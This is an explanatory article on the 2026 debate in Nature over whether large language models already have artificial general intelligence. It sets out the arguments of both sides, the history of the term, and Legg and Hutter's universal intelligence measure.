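# The February 2026 Dispute in Nature over Whether Artificial General Intelligence Has Arrived

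## What was published in February 2026, and by whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad, flexible intelligence like a human's, though researchers disagree about what the term requires. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a Nature essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have already reached it. Later that month, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* and in a short letter to Nature. They argued that these models only approximate intelligent behavior statistically and lack the flexibility and reliability that general intelligence needs.

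The two sides agree that the models do very well on many tests, but disagree about what that proves. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues point out that people judge whether others understand from their behavior, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. The four authors want machines judged the same way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that test results are a poor guide to what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation. They add that a person and a machine can reach the same answer by very different routes, so a matching answer is weak evidence of a matching ability.

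### The texts

Nature published Chen and colleagues' essay on 2 February 2026, on pages 36 to 40 of volume 650. Erika Johnson, who wrote about it for the University of California San Diego, calls it a Comment (an opinion article) invited by Nature. PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, files it under "News" with no abstract. The reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), is on page 792 of the same volume, under Correspondence, Nature's letters column.

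Neither text is a research paper. Both rely on earlier studies, mostly by other people, and their arguments can be no better than those studies. A Comment gives the view of the people who sign it, but some readers took this one as Nature's own. In Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post from 5 February, the writer found it extraordinary that Nature was "essentially saying" that current systems have human-level intelligence. Nature printed the opposite view within weeks.

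The letter is short, and Marcus posted a longer version on Substack, a newsletter platform, on 17 February, noting that the letter had just appeared. The abstract of a preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, matches the opening of the Substack text almost word for word. The Substack text still describes Chen and colleagues as "writing in this journal", which suggests that the three drafted it for Nature and then had to shorten it. Capraro condensed the argument further in a tweet, which the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduced on 18 February. He accused those who claim AGI has arrived of shifting the definition of general intelligence toward benchmark results, mistaking those results for an ability to handle novelty, and ignoring that totally different processes can produce the same output.

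Nature printed at least one more reply, a letter of 9 April that Vannacci also discusses in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*. Its argument is that only the human mind is a black box, and that ignorance about how people think is no reason to say that engineers do not know how their own systems work.

### The authors

The essay's four authors all work at UC San Diego and, according to Johnson, discussed the question for about a year. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, is a philosopher of science. Chen thinks people in the usual debate confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and so demand a perfection from machines that no individual person has. Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning and is known for research on why very large networks predict well on new data when classical statistics suggests they should not. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, studies LLMs.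 He openly acknowledges the limits of that science ("we do not understand why we were successful"), and on this he disagrees with Vannacci's letter. David Danks works on the ethics, psychology and policy of AI, and his remarks to Johnson are mostly about systems that affect the world without a human in between.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue the other side. Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, studies how information spreads and how people judge it. He contributed experiments that compare human and LLM judgments of news sources, and the word "epistemia", which the three use for plausible-sounding text taking the place of weighing evidence. Capraro, of the University of Milan-Bicocca, studies human behavior and has written a book on what LLMs could do for behavioral economics. Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University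 (NYU) who founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and sold it to Uber. He is the best known of the three, as a critic of the claim that LLMs will lead to AGI.

Each team has a computer scientist and at least one person who studies the mind or human behavior, so the dispute does not divide by discipline. To argue that LLMs judge differently from people, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite three recent papers. Quattrociocchi is an author of all three, and Capraro co-wrote one. The papers may still be right, but they are not independent support.

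### What an LLM is, and four terms from the dispute

An LLM is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text. They feed in a passage, such as "The capital of France is", and the network computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually followed. If "Paris" got a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The training program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. To write, the finished network picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and starts again.

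How much a system can learn from predicting the next word is disputed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it can learn a great deal. His argument, as Musser reports it in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is that nobody can predict the next word well across all kinds of text without considerable knowledge of the world. The rebuttal's title describes the same procedure much less favorably, as "statistical approximation".

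Prediction is only the first stage of training. In "post-training", developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, and by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the result. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story about that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from this stage. Many models also work through a problem at length before they answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models "optimize for linguistic plausibility", which fits the first stage well but fits less well once developers have rewarded a model for correct answers, however they sound.

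A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) describes one example, ARC-AGI. In its original form, each task shows a few grids of colored cells before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*Generalization* means doing well on cases that differ from those a system was trained on. For example, there are about 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and hardly any of those multiplications appear in written text. A system that reliably multiplies any such pair must have learned a method.

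Citizens and Technology Lab's *Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* (2026) states that generalization requires a predictable relationship between the known data and the unknown data. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on later, can break that relationship. Suppose a hospital trains a system on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and then buys another make, whose images are slightly darker. The system may start to make mistakes even though the patients are no different.

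*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If an old law exam is online with its answers, a developer may well have included it in the training data, and a correct answer then shows no more than it would from a student who had seen the paper beforehand. Nobody outside the company can use a high score alone to distinguish contamination from generalization. Much of the dispute over benchmarks, which was already under way in 2023, is about this problem.

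### The same argument in October 2023

Before Chen and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had also announced AGI in a magazine essay and drawn a response from Marcus. Their essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, appeared in the autumn of 2023 and made the case for the models of that time. Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford and a former director of research at Google. The two compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now count as the first general-purpose electronic computer although it was slow and unreliable. They emphasized the range of tasks the models could do. Earlier systems did the one task that engineers had trained them for, while the new ones could take on a task that someone had just described, with or without a few worked examples.

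In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply written with the NYU computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus (2023) called this "an epic act of goal-post shifting". Marcus and Davis objected that the models could not count, multiply five-digit numbers or reliably follow the rules of chess, though their training text presumably explained all of these. They doubted the exam scores because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams were in the training data for GPT-4, its leading model. They also argued that a wide range of uses does not amount to general intelligence, since graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good for training neural networks and mining cryptocurrency, and nobody calls them generally intelligent.

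The criticism that such systems struggle with five-digit multiplication is now hard to sustain. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The complaint about uneven abilities has held up better. According to heise online's summary, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 still found general-purpose models failing at simple tasks such as counting objects.

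The two camps disagreed less about exams than their tone suggests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that developers often tune a model narrowly to the kind of question on the test, so a pass means less for a model than for a person. Their real disagreement with Marcus was about what could count against a machine. They would accept the criticism that a given design will not work, because a well-made test can refute it, but not a demand that AGI be built in a particular way. Marcus had long held that a robust system needs machinery for manipulating symbols. The 2026 rebuttal contains no demand for symbols, but it does raise questions about mechanisms. Whether this is a milder form of the same demand depends on whether the mechanism helps to predict where a system will fail.

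Agüera y Arcas has not changed his view. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in September 2026. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so a barely articulate model can already be general. Chen and colleagues go further, claiming that the best models also match human experts in several fields.

### Other announcements in 2026

The essay appeared when others were making similar claims. On 14 January the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital declared "AGI is here, now" in its piece *2026*. It defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and cited the newest coding agents as evidence. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. The firm admitted that agents still fail and that, as an investor, it had no standing to propose a technical definition.

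Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". Days later, he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman*.

In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, how long it would take until an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He explained that the company would not have to last, so a simple app that was popular for a few months would count. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Kahn notes that few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition, and Huang's interpretation makes it very easy to meet.

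Huang made the claim again in September, about Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. That is a fair question to ask Huang, Altman and Sequoia. It applies much less to the four professors in San Diego, which is one reason their version of the claim needs an answer on its merits.

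## How does the Nature essay argue that AGI is already here?

Chen and colleagues take the standard by which people credit one another with general intelligence, apply it to LLMs, and answer the reasons critics give for asking more of a machine. In steps, the argument is:

1. Individual human beings have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists in having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Clear cases, such as people on one side and pocket calculators on the other, show roughly how much is enough.
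3. People attribute it to one another on the evidence of behavior, conversation and problem-solving.
4. The same evidence should count equally for a machine, unless the machine lacks something that general intelligence requires.
5. Current LLMs supply this evidence, and more of it than anyone asks of a person.
6. The things LLMs do lack, such as a body or goals of their own, are not things that general intelligence requires.
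7. Therefore current LLMs have general intelligence, and since they are artificial, AGI exists.

The four assume that humans have general intelligence. Some people think that nothing does, a view the four set aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, was not sure that Turing would have agreed with them. In his 1950 paper, Turing asks whether machines can think, and he uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the essay, raises a related worry that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. If so, a list of what LLMs can and cannot do would be more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

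### The definition

The four start from what they call a common informal definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, quotes this and the fuller account that follows it. Breadth means ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, which a chess program lacks. Depth means strong performance within those domains, "not merely superficial engagement". The four give no cut-off because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Instead, they work from real and imaginary cases, including Einstein, aliens and oracles.

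Feser calls the definition circular. If a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, then the definition uses intelligence to define intelligence. He also thinks the definition cannot distinguish real intelligence from an imitation, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal cannot distinguish it from pyrite.

The charge of circularity is fair against the one-line version of the argument, but the four authors offer that version only as a starting point and rely mostly on cases. This is a respectable method, since people recognized gold by comparing it with samples long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Its weakness is that someone must decide which features of the sample matter. Every undisputed case of general intelligence so far is a living human with a body, a childhood and their own aims, and the argument works only if all of those features are incidental.

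### From behavior to intelligence

The four infer that LLMs have general intelligence from what LLMs can do. This is an *inference to the best explanation*, in which one compares the hypotheses that could account for the evidence and accepts the one that accounts for it best. Suppose a new neighbor talks sensibly about the news, plans a trip and gets the point of a joke. The neighbor might have memorized suitable lines for each occasion, but general competence explains all three much more easily. Each new kind of success makes the narrow explanations less plausible, which is why the four care so much about breadth. They think the evidence from LLMs is now strong enough to conclude that "we are observing AGI of a high degree".

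This kind of inference depends on ruling out other explanations. Memorization on a vast scale is a serious alternative explanation for an LLM's performance, though not for a neighbor's, because the LLM's training data may have included the test material. The same performance can therefore be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar objection at Daily Nous, arguing that the inference has to take account of how the machine came about. The four therefore need successes that memorization cannot explain, and new mathematical problems are much better for this purpose than old bar exams.

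### Four things that general intelligence does not require

The four think that people often demand too much of AGI. According to Johnson, they say a general intelligence need not be perfect, since few experts have perfect knowledge even of their own field, and need not master everything, since no individual can. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people cannot. A general intelligence also doesn't have to work the way a human mind works or be superintelligent. The four blame industry for part of the confusion, because companies looking for profit ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, none of which anyone requires of an individual person.

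The Nature essay rejects perfection, complete mastery and superintelligence as requirements for general intelligence because no person has them. Every person does have human-like workings, so the essay rejects that requirement on different grounds, the theory that intelligence is "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates". On this view, what counts is what a system does, whatever it is made of. Feser grants that intelligence need not always look as it does in humans, but he asks how different a thing may be before it stops counting as intelligent, since a defender of intelligent stones could use the same sentence. Much of the rebuttal attacks the exclusion of human-like workings from the requirements.

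A reader responding to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thought that comparing LLMs with individual people was too generous to LLMs. LLMs have data, memory and energy that no person has, and the reader would expect a human with the same resources to do at least as well. The essay's four writers can answer that this objection concerns efficiency, which they regard as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of it.

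### The three tiers of evidence

No single test is decisive for the four, so they arrange the evidence in tiers, each more demanding than the one before.

| Tier | Evidence | Met by February 2026, according to the four? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
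| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

The best-known result at the Turing-test level is a 2025 study in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. As evidence of expert ability, Chen and colleagues cite olympiad medals, theorems that LLMs helped leading mathematicians prove, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

The argument doesn't need the superhuman tier, since hardly anyone has made a revolutionary discovery. Strictly, it doesn't need most of the expert tier either. The four point out that people credit each other with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

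The essay offers less evidence of breadth than of depth. Olympiads are formal tests, but there is no comparable test of competent practical reasoning, which must make up a large share of "almost all cognitive tasks". Marcus and his co-authors also expect LLMs to fall short in this kind of reasoning.

### Short replies to six objections

The best-known objection is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, and so must fail on truly new problems. According to Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026), the four reply that models have solved new, unpublished mathematical problems and can reason about cases unlike their training data. They also hold that all intelligence has to extract structure from correlations, a claim quoted in the title of the blog post *To what extent is it true that “All intelligence, human or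 artificial…”*.

Readers at Leiter Reports debated the parrot objection in terms of interpolation (filling in between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them). One reader thought an LLM could easily write a Beatles song in the style of Webern, since it has examples of both, but saw no reason to expect an "Eleanor Rigby". Another replied that the distinction barely applies here, because text can vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the training examples, and the range those examples cover is very hard to define. This reply seems right, and it means that critics cannot show that a model only interpolates, nor can the four point to a clean case of extrapolation.

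Another complaint is that LLMs have no *world model*, meaning a representation of their physical environment. The four answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. By that definition, a chatbot has a world model of kitchens if it can predict what leaving the freezer open would do to the ice cream. This makes the question easy to test, but it also changes the question from what is inside the system to what answers it gives.

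The four answer the objection that LLMs know only words by saying that language is "humanity’s most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes the line and objects that the reader has to put the knowledge back in. Brian Leiter gives a more concrete example. Judges sometimes decide a case for political or economic reasons and then write an opinion that mentions only the law. He argues that an LLM trained on the opinions doesn't learn the real reasons, so it decides cases like a law student. The gap is real, though a reader of Leiter's blog fairly called it ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. "Words only" is also out of date, since many models now take in images and sound as well as text.

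The four concede that LLMs do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to set a task, but they deny that intelligence requires such autonomy. They imagine an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked, and argue that it would still count as intelligent. Several philosophers reject the comparison.

The four also address the objection that LLMs have no sense of self. They generally separate what intelligence requires from what evolution happened to give people, and they presumably don't count a sense of self as a requirement. The models' own denials of consciousness are not evidence either way because, as a reader at Leiter Reports pointed out, developers train them to say that they are not conscious.

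Finally, LLMs hallucinate, meaning that they sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. The four reply that this is becoming less common and that people also have false memories and biases and assert them confidently. This shows that error alone does not rule out general intelligence. But a commenter at Daily Nous noted that philosophy professors can tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out, and thought an LLM's errors were completely unpredictable by comparison. Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is itself a cognitive ability, so to the extent that LLMs lack it, their abilities are less broad, even though people also make mistakes.

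### Learning from far more text than a child

Children learn concepts from a few examples, while LLMs need enormous amounts of data. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) estimates that a child gets roughly 10 million to 100 million words in early development and that many current LLMs get 1 trillion to 10 trillion, which is ten thousand to a million times as many.

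The four reply that the comparison "ignores billions of years of evolutionary 'pre-training'", which gave humans useful expectations about the world before any individual began to learn. They also argue that slower learning need not mean less intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one.

The chess example is less conclusive than it seems. The two masters play equally well, but most people would guess that the faster learner is more intelligent. Chen's own description of human thought as "flexible, general competence" suggests that general intelligence includes the ability to learn new things. If it does, then speed of learning is part of what the two sides disagree about.

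The reply about evolution is better because it changes the comparison. If a model's training stands in for evolution as well as childhood, the closest match to a child learning a new word is a trained model picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. LLMs can do this. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues with demonstrating it in 2020, in a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). However, a model may not retain what it learns this way. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compared LLMs that cannot recall earlier conversations to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but added that such patients still have general intelligence.

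Some researchers have trained language models on only the words a child hears. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of videos from children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on tests of grammar, but on tests of meaning and world knowledge they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. The results also varied a good deal between individual children's data.

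A child who hears the word "cup" usually also sees the cup, grabs it and drops it. A transcript leaves out those experiences, along with whatever evolution supplied. So the experiment is equally consistent with the four authors' reply about evolution and with the idea that learning about the world requires a body.

### The demand for a body

The four reject the demand that an intelligent system have a body. They argue that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, or to a brain in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, which "in no way diminished his intelligence". They conclude that general intelligence does not depend on the ability to move, and that the demand for a body is an anthropocentric bias that people seem to apply only to AI.

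Daniel Story called this puzzling in a comment at Daily Nous. The authors characterize AGI by the tasks that humans can do, and some of those tasks involve the motor system or the physical world. A critic who mentions such tasks is applying the authors' own standard, so the authors have little reason to object that it is a human one. Story argues that, by this standard, the radio alien might well be intelligent and still not have AGI.

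The four could reply that moving one's limbs is not a *cognitive* task, but then they would have to explain what "cognitive" covers, which Feser found missing. They could also appeal to the word "almost" in "almost all", but the exception would have to cover a great deal of ordinary work that mixes thinking with physical action. A plumber traces a leak partly by touch, and a nurse's movements help calm a frightened patient.

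A better defense would drop the one-line definition and keep breadth and depth. Mathematics, language, science and much practical reasoning do not obviously require limbs, so Story's objection would then fail. But the four would be making a smaller claim, that LLMs can do a wide range of intellectual work rather than almost everything a human mind can do.

In the same discussion, Will Conner objected to the examples. He thought it illegitimate to compare Hawking, an embodied human being who acted on his own initiative with the help of technology, with a brain in a vat. The timing of Hawking's illness is a further problem, since he fell ill as a student, after some twenty years of moving around and handling things. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it could develop without a body. The radio alien doesn't help much here, since most people will imagine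 a creature that grew up somewhere.

Conner also thinks the four answered the wrong objection. He knows of no serious expert who believes that intelligence requires a human body, and many are happy to call some mollusks intelligent. The four themselves mention the octopus, which is a mollusk. In his view, a body matters because a creature with one receives feedback from its environment and adapts to it, as Hawking did all his life.

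Other recent papers also do not treat limbs as necessary for intelligence. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) defends the embodiment approach but suggests that embodiment is better understood as "situated action" than as having a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence needs grounding, a connection between symbols and the things they stand for, and that a body is only one way to get it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) accepts that understanding human intelligence requires considering the body, but warns against tying intelligence in general to a particular kind of body. These are philosophical arguments, so their agreement proves little.

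The four are therefore right about limbs, but they mostly don't answer Conner's version of the objection. Whether it counts against current AI depends on how much feedback the system gets. A chatbot that answers one question and stops gets almost none, while a coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again gets plenty, though only from software.

When an LLM fails at a task, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks a body or just needs better engineering. At Leiter Reports, a commenter named Cottrell described a test by the economist Gary Smith, who asked the LLMs of the time to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. Cottrell blamed the models' lack of experience of the world. A commenter who works in computer vision suspected that developers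 had added the image components to the language models as an afterthought, and expected the problem to disappear within one to three years. If better training on images is enough to fix the labels, the models did not need a body to place them correctly.

### What the authors think follows for society

Chen and colleagues write that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". They compare this change to the ones Copernicus and Darwin brought about, and expect people to resist it. In 1950, Turing described a "heads in the sand" reaction, in which people hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful if they could. Chen and colleagues sympathize with this worry but do not accept it as an argument. They would like people to respond to their own unease with curiosity, and think that seeing the systems for what they are will make them easier to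 work with.

The four authors do not count autonomy as part of intelligence, but they think AI systems' growing autonomy makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. Danks told Johnson that AI should have ethics and safety "baked in".

This advice would be just as sound if the four were wrong about AGI, since a system that can act without supervision needs safeguards however intelligent it is. The label matters more for how far people trust the systems, and Salvaggio expects its effect on trust to be harmful. He thinks the public often takes "AGI" to mean a machine that is aware of what it knows, and will rely on it for judgments it cannot make.

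## What did "artificial general intelligence" mean, and has the bar been lowered?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the claim that AGI has arrived depends on a change in what the term means. They say researchers introduced it for systems with "robust, flexible competence" across a wide range of environments and tasks, and that this meaning stayed much the same for years. Then, they argue, some people weakened it, partly for commercial reasons, by equating AGI with high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. For the original standard they cite a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, a 2014 account by Ben Goertzel, and a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, including Gary Marcus.

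If the three are right, Chen and colleagues have made their case by changing what "artificial general intelligence" means. But the works that the three cite disagree with one another, and on some points they are closer to the essay than to the rebuttal.

### Where the term came from

Chen and colleagues trace their idea back to Alan Turing and write that the machines he envisioned have now arrived. At Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing had general intelligence in mind, because Turing's precise idea of universality was about computation. A universal Turing machine can do whatever any other Turing machine can do, once it is given a description of that machine. Easwaran sees no clear sign that Turing would have applied this idea to intelligence. He finds it more natural to read Turing as holding that intelligence is behavior well suited to a range of circumstances, which presumably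 includes being quick enough. A universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, so it could well be less intelligent. Chen and colleagues' argument loses little if Easwaran is right, because it needs only the premise that people have general intelligence.

The term is much younger. IBM credits Goertzel, an AI researcher, with popularizing it in a 2007 book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, at the suggestion of Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel wanted a contrast with "narrow AI", meaning programs that can do only one task, such as playing chess or forecasting sales.

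In *Turing cycles*, P. D. Magnus argues instead that people needed a new term because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover every kind of machine learning. Goertzel's book came out before most of that marketing, so IBM's version is more plausible. Magnus's better point is that the essay shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". People have general intelligence, but "AGI" makes readers think of C-3PO or Commander Data, and many use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". Chen and colleagues explicitly separate AGI from superintelligence, so the shift does not invalidate their argument. But readers can accept the claim about general intelligence and come away believing the larger one that "AGI" suggests.

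### Legg and Hutter's measure

The oldest of the three definitions is also the most exact. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what definitions by psychologists and AI researchers had in common. They defined intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula.

In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player earns a reward for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the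 guess.

The formula adds up how well the agent does in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
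- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) is the instruction to add up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

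Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 in each scores 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.525, which is slightly higher, although the specialist does much better in the simplest environment. A specialist that had mastered only the 3-bit environment would score just 0.125.

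Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is a specialist of this last kind. It can only play chess, which has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually picks the best one. They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

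This is good support for part of the rebuttal. The formula gives higher scores to agents that adapt to environments they have never encountered, which a fixed list of questions does not measure. Legg and Hutter also criticized an existing test made of letter sequences (such as "a, d, g, j", followed by "m") because the test-taker only looks at a pattern and never acts on anything. They wrote that to succeed in the real world, you have to be "more than an insightful spectator".

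They also distinguished a definition from a test, using random sequences as an example. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. If they instead defined it as any sequence that passes a certain set of tests, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passes them all. A developer who trains a model on a benchmark does something similar, and this is the best version of the rebuttal's complaint about benchmarks.

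### What the formula does not contain

Legg and Hutter do not support the rebuttal on every point. Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticize behavioral definitions for ignoring underlying mechanisms, but Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves out how the agent works inside. In the formula, π is only a rule that connects histories to actions. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and say they do not care "whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside".

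The philosopher Ned Block had challenged the Turing test with an imaginary machine that passes it by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine really did succeed in a huge range of environments, its absurd inefficiency would not matter. Likewise, they count understanding only as far as it affects performance. They quote and reject the view of another researcher, R. R. Gudwin, who wanted to examine a system's architecture and algorithms before judging its intelligence. Gudwin would have been a more suitable authority for the rebuttal than Legg and Hutter.

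Quattrociocchi and colleagues also count "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards and fault LLMs for lacking persistent goals. In the formula, an agent pursues a goal that it does not choose. It tries to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. The environment also acts first. So an agent that waits to be given a task can still score highly, as long as it then carries the task through.

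The definition also does not include reliability as a separate requirement. Its formula is a weighted average, so an agent can fail completely in some environments and make up for it in others. "Resistance to systematic failure", another of the rebuttal's criteria, is reasonable, but it does not follow from this definition.

No one can say whether a current model meets the 2007 standard, because the standard has no pass mark. Its scale runs from an agent that acts at random to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always makes the best possible choice, and the human level isn't marked on it. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score lower than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses.

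The score is also impossible to calculate exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the measure "is not straightforward". The weights are open to dispute too. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects that justification. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that they see no evidence that the original standards have been met. For this standard, that is correct but uninformative, because no evidence could show that a system had met it.

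### Other definitions from the same years

Legg and Hutter quoted Goertzel's 2006 definition, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", and noted that it stresses the difficulty of the environment, while theirs stresses variety. Their formula gives simple environments the most weight, so a system that excels at a few very hard tasks should rate higher by Goertzel's definition than by theirs. They doubted that the difference mattered much to Goertzel, who expected a system he was building to do extremely well on a measure closely related to theirs. The rebuttal cites his later account for its emphasis on open-ended learning and on solving problems in any domain.

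Some of their contemporaries held views much closer to the ones the rebuttal calls recent. In 2002 Hassan Masum and colleagues defined intelligence empirically as "doing well at a broad range of tasks." A year later Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed that a machine is intelligent if and only if it excels at every recognized test of human intelligence. Both definitions concern intelligence in general and don't use the term AGI, but they show that people were defining machine intelligence by broad performance, and even by test results, before Goertzel's book appeared and long before companies sold LLMs.

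The objection to such definitions is just as old. Legg and Hutter thought that human intelligence tests were too centered on people and relied on assumptions that a machine could violate. Nobody suspects a person who solves a number puzzle and a verbal analogy of using a separate program written for each kind of question, but a computer might be doing that, and it might be "next to useless" outside the test.

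### Marcus, Legg and the typical person

In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive and published his own definition of it as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He also asked Legg for a definition and remembers no controversy between them at the time.

A year later Legg wrote on Twitter that AGI was not far off. By AGI he now meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. He added that some people wanted to "set the AGI bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", and took this as a sign of how much progress there had been. Marcus replied in a Substack post that Legg was the one who had moved the goalposts, and compared the change to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Ordinary untrained people could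 meet three of the five criteria in Marcus's bet with Musk, but not the other two. Marcus says the field had generally found the criteria reasonable.

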